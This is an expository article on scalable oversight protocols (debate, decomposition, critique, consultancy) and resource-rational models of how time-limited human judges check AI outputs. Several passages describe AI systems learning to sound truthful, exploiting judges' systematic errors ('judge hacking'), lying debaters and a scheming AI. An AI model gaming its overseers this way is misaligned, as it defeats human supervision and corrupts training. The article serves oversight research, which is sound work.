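# Designing AI Oversight Around the Limited Time and Effort of Human Judges

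## How debate, decomposition and critique depend on a human judge

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work they could not check by themselves. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the goal as supervision that stays reliable after models reach and pass roughly human-level performance. Scalable oversight methods, called protocols, use AI systems to help a person, called the judge, reach a verdict on an AI's output. Some papers call the judge an "evaluator" or "rater", and in many experiments a weaker AI model replaces the person to save time and money.

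Developers need these verdicts mainly to train their models, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their scores, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model rates highly. This works as long as people can recognise good work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) separates three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, people can demonstrate the task themselves, such as classifying an image. At the second, they cannot do the task but can recognise success, as when a robot does a backflip. At the hardest, they cannot tell whether an answer is right, because judging it requires too much background knowledge or its flaws are too subtle. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris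 and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. No single person can take in enough of the situation to judge, and the results may take years to appear.

When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the judge's mistakes pass into the model. If a judge tends to approve reports that sound confident and cite many references, the reward model learns that these features predict approval, and the AI learns to supply them whether or not its findings are correct. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, describe the extreme case, in which annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones and RLHF teaches a model merely to sound truthful. Limited time makes the problem worse. Outputs grow longer and more complex with each model generation, and Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI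 Complementarity for AI Safety*, warn that the errors people make under time pressure end up in the trained system. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

A protocol can also be used to check a system already in use, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes from using it in training. A wrong verdict in such a check lets one bad output through, whereas one in training shapes later outputs.

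### One question, three protocols

Irving and colleagues explain debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" The question also suits decomposition and critique, since a good answer depends on facts the traveller may not know and on preferences only the traveller has.

In debate, two AI systems give opposing answers to a question and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge then reads the exchange and names a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might propose Alaska and Bob might propose Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who decided at this point would pick Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so the judge would pick him again unless Alice has a reply.

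In a debate, the human judge reads the whole exchange, compares the two sides and makes a single decision at the end. The judge never has to survey every travel destination in the world or list every consideration, because the debaters select a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Whether that claim holds depends on the judge as well as the debaters.

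One easily underrated part of the judge's job is knowing when to stop the debate. In the example, a judge could have felt sure after the second statement and again after the third, for opposite answers. Irving and colleagues would therefore end the debate only when a debater resigns, seeing no further statement that could change the judge's mind. Michael and colleagues instead let their judges choose when to stop, but penalized them for continuing. A judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. For a well-calibrated judge, another round raises the expected score only if it is expected to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty.

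The judge must also follow the rules of the debate. If Alice had responded to Bob's "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, even if the traveller would love Hawaii, because Alice has conceded that her first answer was not the best. An ordinary reader may well judge the destinations instead of the debaters. People cannot judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues propose training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Mistakes in the human verdicts would then spread to the debates the model judges.

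Decomposition splits a hard question into smaller ones. In iterated amplification, a version proposed by Christiano and colleagues, a person thinks of a subquestion and an AI answers it. After a fixed number of these rounds, the person writes an answer to the original question. For the trip, the person might ask which places are warm in February, which of them the traveller can enter with their current documents, and what each would cost. The AI then trains on the combined answers, which prepares it for harder subquestions, and the cycle repeats.

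In decomposition, the human chooses what to ask and decides how to combine the subanswers. Combining them means making judgments such as whether better weather is worth a more expensive flight. Christiano and colleagues keep a person in the process because the only standard for a good answer is how the person combines the parts. As with debate, they train a model to imitate the person, so the person's habits in asking and combining carry over to cases that no person sees.

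If the traveller never thinks of passports, no subquestion will cover them, but an opposing debater has every reason to mention them. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage of debate, which can work even when humans can't find the right subquestion. They also compare how many steps each method needs. With 64 possible destinations and a traveller who can rank any two, a debate takes two statements, in which one debater names a place and the other names a better one if it exists. Decomposition by halving the list takes six levels to reach single places. The short debate works only if the opponent can find a better place when there is one.

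A critique is an AI-written statement of flaws in a piece of work, meant to help a human judge evaluate it. Suppose an AI is asked where to go on holiday and answers, "Bali, for the beaches and the warm weather." A critic, which may be the same model, writes that the answer overlooks the traveller's passport. The judge first decides whether the critique is valid and helpful, then judges the answer with the critique in mind. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model summarised the setting of a story about a king as a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game, Minecraft.

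The key assumption behind critique is that checking a critique is easier than checking the work, just as confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding it. In the passport case, looking up the delivery date takes minutes, and the hard part was thinking to do it. But a critique can be wrong, or correct but irrelevant, and nobody in this protocol has the task of answering it, for example by mentioning the expedited service. Saunders and colleagues have their model produce a critique even when the answer is perfect, and use a separate score to estimate whether the critique is any good. A judge who accepts every critique still relies on unchecked claims, now in the objections rather than the answer.

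### What researchers compare the protocols with

To learn whether a second debater adds anything, researchers need a condition without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single AI or human expert argues for one assigned answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. For example, a coin toss might assign the consultant to argue for Bali. The consultant would describe the beaches and not mention the passport, and the judge could ask about obstacles but would have to think to do so. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, with a lone, unreliable expert who is openly adversarial whenever the assigned answer is wrong.

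In consultancy, the AI's assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always defers, accepting the answer without checking it, scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for. If it picks correctly nine times in ten, a judge who always defers scores 90 per cent without catching any of the errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, consider open consultancy closer to one real worry about oversight, that knowing a capable model's answer will bias the judge towards it.

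The term "open consultancy" has two meanings. Roger coined it in *Open consultancy* (2024) for a setup in which the AI chooses which side to argue and is trained with more reward the more it convinces the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) drops the training requirement and only lets the AI choose its side. Roger argues that with the training step even a scheming AI will argue for the truth, provided that the best case for the true answer convinces this judge more than the best case for the false one. A commenter on the post doubted this condition, because a non-expert might accept a plausible proof that the square root of three is rational and, on another day, a plausible proof that it is irrational, and notice the contradiction only on seeing the two together.

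The choice of comparison can decide how good a protocol looks. Kenton and colleagues call assigned consultancy a weak baseline because the judge hears only the wrong side half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show the opposite danger with an imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. With a mostly truthful model, OpenTrust would score very well on accuracy while providing no oversight. They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by lying. If a judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log score is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust the difference is zero, because the judge believes the AI either way.

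Oversight of AI that outperforms everyone is also hard to test, because nobody could mark the judge's answers. Irving and colleagues suggested using a gap in knowledge to stand in for the gap in ability, by giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see. This approach is called information asymmetry. Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and colleagues in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), used science-fiction stories that the debaters or consultant could read and the judge could not. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge saw arguments and short verified quotations, which on average could reveal at most 1.8 per cent of a story per round. The judge can seldom guess the answer, but the experimenters know it and can mark the judge's decision. The gap is artificial, however. Kenton and colleagues object that future systems will also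 differ from people in reasoning and skill, so they add tasks in which a weaker judge model sees everything that the debaters see.

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a broader design that she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed both good and bad research. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the design and measures the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, explains that if a protocol lifts non-experts to expert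 level, that is some evidence that it could lift experts beyond their own level.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys in place of experts. For one task, they used a time limit to make participants non-experts. Participants had five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words, which they could have understood in 15 to 30 minutes.

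### Random and systematic error

A judge's accuracy on a single pass doesn't show whether the errors are random or systematic, and the difference matters for every one of these protocols. Suppose two judges each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get about 70 right. The first makes random errors, with a 30 per cent chance of getting any question wrong each time it is asked. The second always gets the same 30 wrong, perhaps because they depend on paperwork that this judge never considers. If each judge answered every question several times, with no memory of earlier verdicts, taking the majority verdict would reduce the first judge's errors but not the second's.

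| Verdicts per question | Expected correct, random error | Correct, systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 78 | 70 |
| 11 | 92 | 70 |
| 25 | 98 | 70 |

Correcting random error by majority vote takes eleven readings instead of one. The extra readings don't correct systematic error, and they can make the final verdict less accurate. If a judge is wrong about a question 70 per cent of the time, the majority of eleven verdicts will be wrong 92 per cent of the time.

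Irving and colleagues note the same limit in training: a model that learns to copy human answers can improve on them only by removing unsystematic errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), applies this to protocols. Enough samples of a judge's answers will average out random errors, but a judge who is systematically wrong has to be asked different questions. For the traveller, that means a question about how long an expedited passport takes, instead of another about whether Bali is better than Alaska. The difference matters more in training, because the AI can learn to exploit a mistake that recurs. Winning approval this way, instead of by being right, is called judge hacking.

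Limited time produces both random and systematic errors. A hurried judge misses a line here and there, while a judge who relies on a habitual shortcut misses the same thing every time. A protocol's designer therefore has to decide how much to assume about how judges spend their effort.

One answer is to model the judge's effort. Resource-rational analysis, a branch of psychology that weighs the effort of thinking against its benefit, offers a way to predict where a person will look closely, and designers could fit the protocol to that prediction. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from UK AISI, asks a related question about whether raters can learn how much time a choice deserves. Another answer is to assume little about the judge, for instance only that the judge errs on at most a small fraction of questions and that we don't know which, and to look for guarantees that hold for any such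 judge. A third is to change who judges. Irving and colleagues listed majority votes among several people, extra weight for the better judges, and training, and Shi and colleagues study ways to combine human verdicts with those of AI models.

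## What a resource-rational model of a judge says

Economists and psychologists long modelled people as choosing the action with the highest expected utility. To find an action's expected utility, the decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The model assumes that this calculation takes no time or effort, so a judge who fitted it would read every line of an AI's report and follow up every reference. From the 1970s onwards, Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists showed that people break the model's rules in systematic ways. They attributed this to heuristics, mental shortcuts that are fast but sometimes wrong.

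Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis* that the list of heuristics has since grown so long that it is hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation. Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe the same problem for engineers whose systems have to work with people, in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. Expected utility theory makes predictions for any situation, but many of them are false. A list of biases is accurate for the situations psychologists have studied, but few of those resemble judging an AI that knows more than the judge.

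Resource-rational analysis still treats decision-making as maximising, but it subtracts the time and effort of thinking from the value of the decision. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that a good way of deciding must suit both the environment and the limits of the mind. He proposed that people "satisfice", meaning they take the first option that is good enough. In an example from Lieder and Griffiths, a person wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so the person takes it without looking at the other five.

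How long a judge should keep looking depends on the value of looking further. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a general rule for this in the early 1990s. They called their subject metareasoning, which Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, describes as working out how to solve a problem with a limited amount of computation. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) give the full rule in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for the time and effort it takes. A reasoner should always perform the most valuable computation available and stop when none has a positive value.

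For a judge, a computation might be rereading a paragraph, looking up a reference or redoing a sum. Michael and colleagues gave their debate judges this kind of problem by deducting 0.05 points for each further round, so the judges had to weigh what they might learn from another round against the penalty.

Russell later applied the same thinking to whole programs. A program is "bounded-optimal" for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths apply this standard to the human brain. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) note that proposals in AI safety have since taken up the approach because the people AI systems are meant to serve have limited cognitive abilities.

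### The formula

For a single decision, Lieder and Griffiths define the best strategy as follows:

best *h* = the *h* in *H* that maximises E[*u*(result)] − E[cost(*t*, *ρ*, *λ*)]

In words, it is the strategy whose result has the highest expected value after subtracting the expected value of the time and effort spent thinking. E stands for expected value, an average over what might happen given the environment, the person's brain, and what the person has seen and believes at the start.

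| Symbol | Meaning | Example for a judge |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | A strategy for reaching a decision | Read the summary, then accept |
| *H* | All the strategies this person's brain can carry out | Leaves out memorising a 200-page report |
| *u*(result) | The value of what the decision leads to | High if the verdict is right |
| *t* | How long the strategy takes | Ten minutes |
| *ρ* | The mental resources it uses or blocks | Attention and working memory |
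| *λ* | What those resources would be worth elsewhere, per unit of time | Higher if more reports are waiting |

The set *H* matters because the best strategy for a computer may be impossible for a person. Griffiths gives the example of a Rubik's cube, which a computer can always solve in 20 moves or fewer by looking up the solution in a huge table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their method fits in a short booklet. It may well be the best method that a human brain can use.

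The cost in the formula is an opportunity cost, since time spent on one decision can't be spent on the next. A judge with forty answers in the queue should therefore check each one less thoroughly than a judge with four, even if both care equally about getting them right.

Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved this formula already, and that the solution is often a simple rule that people apply without calculating anything. They also give a version of the formula for a person with limited experience, in which the best strategy is the one that does best on average across all the environments consistent with the person's experience. A judge who has seen only reliable AI systems could follow a sensible strategy by this standard and still be badly prepared for an unreliable one.

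### How researchers build and test such a model

A resource-rational analysis has five steps. Applied to a judge who must accept or reject an AI's answer, they would go like this:

1. Describe the problem and what a perfect solution would be, here accepting all the right answers and no wrong ones.
2. Propose which mental operations the judge can use, what each one costs, and how much a more accurate verdict is worth.
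3. Calculate which strategy built from those operations makes the best trade-off.
4. Compare the strategy's predictions, such as which answers the judge checks and for how long, with what real judges do.
5. If the predictions are wrong, revise the problem or the assumed operations and costs, then repeat.

The researcher may stop once the assumptions are realistic enough, even if people still depart from the predictions.

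The fourth step is difficult because thinking is hard to observe, so Consul and colleagues use a task that makes it visible. Participants see a map with a hidden reward or penalty at each location, and they can click on a location to reveal its value for a fee. Once they start to move, they can't click any more. Each click stands for one step of planning, so the researchers can see what a participant considered and in what order. A participant's score is the total reward along the chosen path minus the fees.

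In planning research that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, but they agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. The model was much better at predicting how well people would do than what they would do next. Predicting what people will do next matters more for oversight, because a designer wants to know which parts of an answer a judge will skip.

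A designer with enough data could skip the theory and train a model directly on people's choices. Ho and Griffiths describe a neural network trained on choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, which predicted people's choices better than any existing psychological theory. A mixture of the classic theories reached the same accuracy with far less data. Ho and Griffiths warn that models trained in one domain can perform poorly in a related one, whereas adapting a resource-rational model only requires specifying the new task's operations and how much time and effort they take.

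### Deciding from a few mental samples

When many people make the same judgment, their average is often close to the best possible answer, but their individual answers vary widely. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) discusses an experiment in which people predicted a cake's total baking time after being told it had been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best statistical prediction. The individual answers were spread out much like real baking times, as if each person had thought of one or two cakes and answered from those.

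Vul and colleagues call each imagined possibility a sample. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might draw a single sample, imagining a jam in the tunnel, and take the bridge.

To see how much accuracy this loses, suppose that, given everything the person knows, one of two options has a probability *p* of being right, where *p* is at least 0.5. An ideal decision-maker always picks that option and is right with probability *p*. A person who draws several samples picks the option that most of them favour. If most samples favour the better option with probability *q*, the person is right with probability *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). The table shows this probability as a percentage. Guessing would give 50 per cent in every row.

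| *p* | 1 sample | 3 samples | 5 samples | 25 samples | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 50.5 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 51.9 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99 |

If all values of *p* from 0.5 to 1 are equally common, one sample gives 67 per cent correct answers on average, three samples give 70 per cent, and the ideal is 75 per cent. One sample therefore gives two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

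More samples also take time that the person could spend on other decisions. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, each action takes one second, and each correct choice earns a dollar. Guessing every time earns about $50. If each sample also takes a second, taking one per decision leaves time for only 50 decisions, so even perfect accuracy would earn no more than $50. Vul and colleagues calculate that when a right choice gains as much as a wrong one loses, a single sample is best if acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. Higher stakes justify more samples, and Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people chose the better option more consistently as the pay increased.

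A judge who decides this way makes mostly random errors. Vul and colleagues cite studies in which one person's repeated guesses had independent errors, so taking the majority of several verdicts from the same judge should help. But the samples come from the judge's own beliefs, so a traveller who never thinks about passports will not imagine one arriving late, no matter how many trips to Bali they imagine.

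### How much time each choice deserves

The same table shows that a judge should spend little time on very easy or very hard choices and more on those in between. When *p* is 0.99, further samples add little after the first. When *p* is 0.55, 25 samples improve on guessing by less than two percentage points, and even unlimited thought would improve on it by only five. Extra thinking helps most when *p* is around 0.7, where going from one sample to 25 raises accuracy from 58 to 69 per cent.

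A "hard" choice here is one that stays nearly even after the person has used everything they know. A judge facing such a choice gains little from thinking longer about the same material, but new evidence could change *p* itself. An opposing debater who mentions the passport may help more than another hour of comparing Alaska with Bali.

A judge can easily spend too long on hard choices, because they can't tell in advance which choices are hard. A natural rule is to keep drawing samples until one option is ahead by a fixed number, say three. If every sample favours the same option, this takes three samples. If each sample is equally likely to favour either option, it takes nine on average. A judge following this rule therefore spends the most time on the choices where thinking helps least, unless they also learn when to give up.

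People also sometimes take too long to decide. Lieder and Griffiths report that in simple perception tasks, such as deciding whether more dots are moving left or right, participants gathered more evidence than was optimal before deciding.

A judge also has to divide attention among the considerations within one choice. In a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix, which Lieder and Griffiths describe, a person attends to a consideration if it varies a lot, matters to the choice and takes little effort to think about. The person assumes a default value for everything else. If passports have always been in order, the traveller assumes that this one is too. This is usually a sensible way to save effort, but the traveller will make the same mistake every time a passport is not in order.

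### Anchoring as adjustment that stops early

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the share. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates than people who had seen a low one. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people start from an initial value, the anchor, and adjust it too little.

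Lieder (2017) proposes in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that people adjust their estimates too little because each adjustment takes time. The model uses Metropolis–Hastings, an algorithm from statistics that starts from some value and repeatedly proposes a change, which it accepts or rejects depending on how probable the new value is. After enough rounds the starting value no longer matters, but early results are still biased towards it. Lieder explains in *Burn-in, Bias, and the Rationality of Anchoring* that these early results can already be fairly accurate. Since every round takes time, a person may therefore do best to stop while the estimate is still biased.

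If this is right, people should adjust more when the penalty for errors is high and less when the penalty for taking time is high. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* by asking people to predict when a bus would leave, based on its timetable and some earlier departures. Participants lost either nothing or 30 points for each second they took, and either nothing or 10 points for each unit of error. The analysis included the 24 of 30 participants who understood the task well enough. The table shows how far they moved from their starting guess towards the right answer, as a percentage of the whole distance.

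| | Errors free | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time free | 43.6 | 57.8 |
| Time costs points | 19.6 | 42.5 |

If the right answer was 20 minutes away from their starting guess, participants would on average have moved about 12 minutes towards it when they lost points only for errors, and about 4 minutes when they lost points only for time. The researchers had to infer these starting guesses from the answers. In a second experiment they supplied the starting guesses, and people again adjusted less when time was penalised and more when errors were.

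A judge who reads an AI's answer before forming an opinion can use that answer as an anchor. If the judge then adjusts too little, the verdict will be systematically biased towards the AI's answer. According to the model, easing time pressure or increasing the penalty for mistakes should reduce this bias.

### When a sensible judge checks an answer

A simple example applies the formula to oversight. An AI's answer is right with probability *p*. If it is wrong, a check finds the error with probability *d*. Accepting a wrong answer causes a loss *L*, and checking takes time and effort *c*, measured in the same units as *L*. For simplicity, the example assumes that the check never raises a false alarm and that finding an error avoids the whole loss.

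The judge can choose between two strategies. Accepting without a check has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. Checking first costs *c*, plus the expected loss from errors that the check misses, which is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is the cheaper strategy when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the gain from checking, which is the chance of an error times the chance of finding it times the loss avoided. Let *d* be 0.4 and *L* be 10.

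| *p* | Cost of checking, *c* | Gain from checking | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Check |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Check |

Checking the less reliable AI gains the judge 1.0 and takes 0.5 in time and effort. The same check on the more reliable AI gains only 0.2, so a sensible judge defers to that AI. A more reliable AI therefore gets less scrutiny even when the judge isn't lazy and hasn't misplaced their trust.

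The judge in this example stops checking when *p* passes 0.875, so a slight improvement in the AI at that point makes the results worse. Just below 0.875, one answer in eight is wrong and the judge catches 40 per cent of the errors, so accepted errors make up 7.5 per cent of all answers. Just above it, the judge catches none and the share rises to 12.5 per cent. It doesn't fall back to 7.5 per cent until the AI is right 92.5 per cent of the time. The judge is no worse off, because the time saved makes up for the extra errors. But a developer who trains a model on the verdicts gets the errors and may not care about the judge's time.

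In the last row of the table, someone points the judge to the doubtful step in the answer, which cuts the cost of checking from 0.5 to 0.1. Checking is now worthwhile even at *p* = 0.95, and wrong answers that get through fall from 5 to 3 per cent of all answers. But if the pointer often leads to the wrong step, *d* falls, and once *d* is below 0.2 the judge is better off ignoring the pointer and deferring.

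The rule depends on what the judge believes and stands to lose. A judge who thinks that *p* is 0.95 when it is really 0.75 will skip a check that would have been worth twice the effort. A paid rater who loses only 1 by accepting a wrong answer should never make a check that takes 0.5 in effort, because the expected gain is only 0.4 even if the answer is certain to be wrong. Experiments on how people rely on AI advice are needed to find out whether they follow such a rule.

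### Objections and replies

Critics of resource-rational analysis say it can explain any behaviour if the researcher is free to choose how much time or effort a mental task takes. If one judge never checks and another always does, the researcher can assume that checking takes the first judge more effort. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs raise this problem in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. They note that researchers have assumed limits on time in one study, on memory in another and on the effort of communicating in a third. They would rather limit every model by the amount of information a mental process can carry.

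Lieder and Griffiths reply that time limits do differ from memory limits. They agree that researchers should measure costs independently where possible, and otherwise test the model on data it was not built to explain. They admit that such measurement is still difficult. The bus experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the costs in points before anyone made a prediction.

Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, used a fitted model to help new people manage a simulated farm. The model, based on participants in an earlier study, assumed that people plan only one step ahead. The researchers used it to calculate which intermediate goal would help most, and new participants who received that goal did better than those who did not. For a judge, reading time is easy to measure and payment can set the cost of a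 mistake. The unpleasantness of checking a long proof is much harder to measure, and inferring it from the same verdicts the model is meant to explain does not test the model.

Another objection is that finding the best strategy may be harder than solving the original problem. To value one computation exactly, a reasoner has to consider all the computations that might follow it. Consul and colleagues say this is generally intractable, meaning the work grows too fast to be practical. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) likewise finds that exact methods work only for small problems. A busy judge seems unlikely to find the best strategy if computers can't.

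Lieder and Griffiths answer that people don't need to find the best strategy, since they already have good ones through evolution and learning. Researchers can also use approximations, such as valuing each computation as if it were the last. In one study of how people search for information, that short-sighted rule correctly predicted their suboptimal choices.

The answer is weaker for judges of AI than for most people. Learning needs practice and feedback, and someone who judges answers that nobody can verify may never find out which verdicts were wrong. Lieder and Griffiths also name new environments and rare situations as difficult cases for the theory. It is more reasonable to expect near-optimal effort from judges who have practised on questions with known answers.

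Advice can also be harmful if the adviser misjudges a person's limits. Lieder and Griffiths warn that a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold four.

The third objection is that some biases persist when people have little reason to save effort. If people anchor to save time, they should stop when they have plenty of time and a good reason to be accurate. Lieder's review of earlier experiments found that paying people for accuracy usually failed to reduce the bias when the experimenter had supplied the anchor. Even in the bus experiment, participants who were penalised for errors but not for taking longer covered only 57.8 per cent of the distance.

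One reply is that the incentives in the bus experiment were tiny. A hundred points were worth one cent, so an error of one unit cost a tenth of a cent. Another reply is that participants had other things to do, so their time had value. But this second reply raises the first objection again, because it explains the remaining bias by the value of that time, which nobody measured.

Experiments by Joseph Simmons and colleagues, which Lieder also reviews, provide the better reply. Rewarding accuracy made people adjust further, even from an anchor supplied by someone else, but only if they knew which way to adjust. By the same reasoning, paying judges more or giving them more time would do little to correct a bias towards the AI's answer unless they also had some idea of how the answer might be wrong.

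## The case for building protocols around a model of effort

Every protocol has settings, such as how long an argument may be, how many rounds a debate lasts and which claims a person checks. Supporters of modelling the judge want to base these settings on measurements of how people behave. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. They held an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which one debater told the truth and the other lied. The layperson judging it misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding, but did not know what the judge was thinking. In their next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout.

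Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. It would help judges who can follow a good argument, and who drop a bias once someone points it out, reach verdicts they could not have reached alone, but judges who like to hear their prejudices confirmed would reward the debater who confirms them. Their intuition, they say, is that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. Finding out whether people are above that threshold takes experiments, which can begin before AI improves because people can play the debaters. Their questions for social scientists include whether judging skill carries over from one subject to another and whether limits on the debaters' style make debates easier to judge.

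UK AISI treats the whole task as a "mechanism design problem". Mechanism design is the part of economics that chooses the rules of a game to produce a desired result, given how the players will behave. An auctioneer, for example, compares bidding rules by predicting how people will bid under each. Here the players are raters with limited attention and systematic biases, and the desired result is a model that produces good outputs. The designer can vary how much weight confident ratings get, how long raters reflect, whether they confer, and what help they get from other AI systems. The designer would have to try all these rules to compare them without some prediction of how raters will respond.

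*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) argues that human judgements are critical at every stage of alignment training, yet researchers have hardly examined the psychology behind them. It names five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and checking beyond the checker's expertise. A model of effort directly addresses attention, and partly addresses bias and checking. It helps little with contested values, since two people who disagree about what is good may still disagree after unlimited thought. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop call by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, adds that researchers have rarely applied decades of findings on anchoring and satisficing to people who evaluate open-ended text.

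All of this supports studying judges, but modelling their effort makes sense only if people's reliance on AI changes in a regular way with costs and benefits, and if a designer can adjust them.

### Does reliance follow costs and benefits?

The most direct evidence comes from *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023). In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze in one study, the difficulty of the AI's explanation in two, and the pay for a correct answer in another. All three affected how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, people overrelied on the AI less often when the explanation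 was simpler than the task and when a correct answer paid more.

Both results fit the rule that a judge checks when the expected gain is greater than the effort. A simple explanation lowers the effort, and higher pay raises the gain. The rule may also explain why explanations had no effect in many earlier experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some of those explanations did not make the AI's answer much easier to check.

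Their fifth study put a price on effort by adapting a method called cognitive effort discounting. People choose between a demanding task for more money and an easy one for less, and the researcher adjusts the amounts until they have no preference. The difference in pay at that point is the price of the extra effort. A designer could price the effort of checking an AI's report in the same way.

A maze is a favourable case, though, because anyone who traces the suggested route finds out whether it leads to the exit. A judge overseeing an AI may work hard on a check and still miss the error, and the maze studies don't show how people behave when effort often fails.

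Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, have a different account of why people defer to AI. They think people rarely examine each suggestion, and instead form general rules about whether and when to follow the AI. They tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt this habit, for instance by requiring people to decide before they see the AI's advice. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that they recruited 200 crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk. The designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

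The two accounts are compatible if people weigh costs and benefits when they form a habit rather than each time they use it. Their predictions still differ. Making one check easier should lead judges who decide case by case to check that claim more often, but it may not affect judges who follow a habit until they have reason to revise it. A designer would therefore have to measure how judges behave over many verdicts. Because people differ, a model of the average judge could also fit few actual judges.

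Later results are mixed. De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) ran two experiments, in which people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text. Partial explanations, which left some of the thinking to the person, reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, though the effect again depended on the person and on how hard the task was. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, used a board game and a simulated radiology task. Explanations made people faster but did not make them less likely to follow a wrong AI, and sometimes made them more likely to. People may have used the explanations to save time instead of to check the AI. That would fit a cost–benefit account, but so would the opposite result, so the study supports the account only if somebody measures the time and effort involved beforehand.

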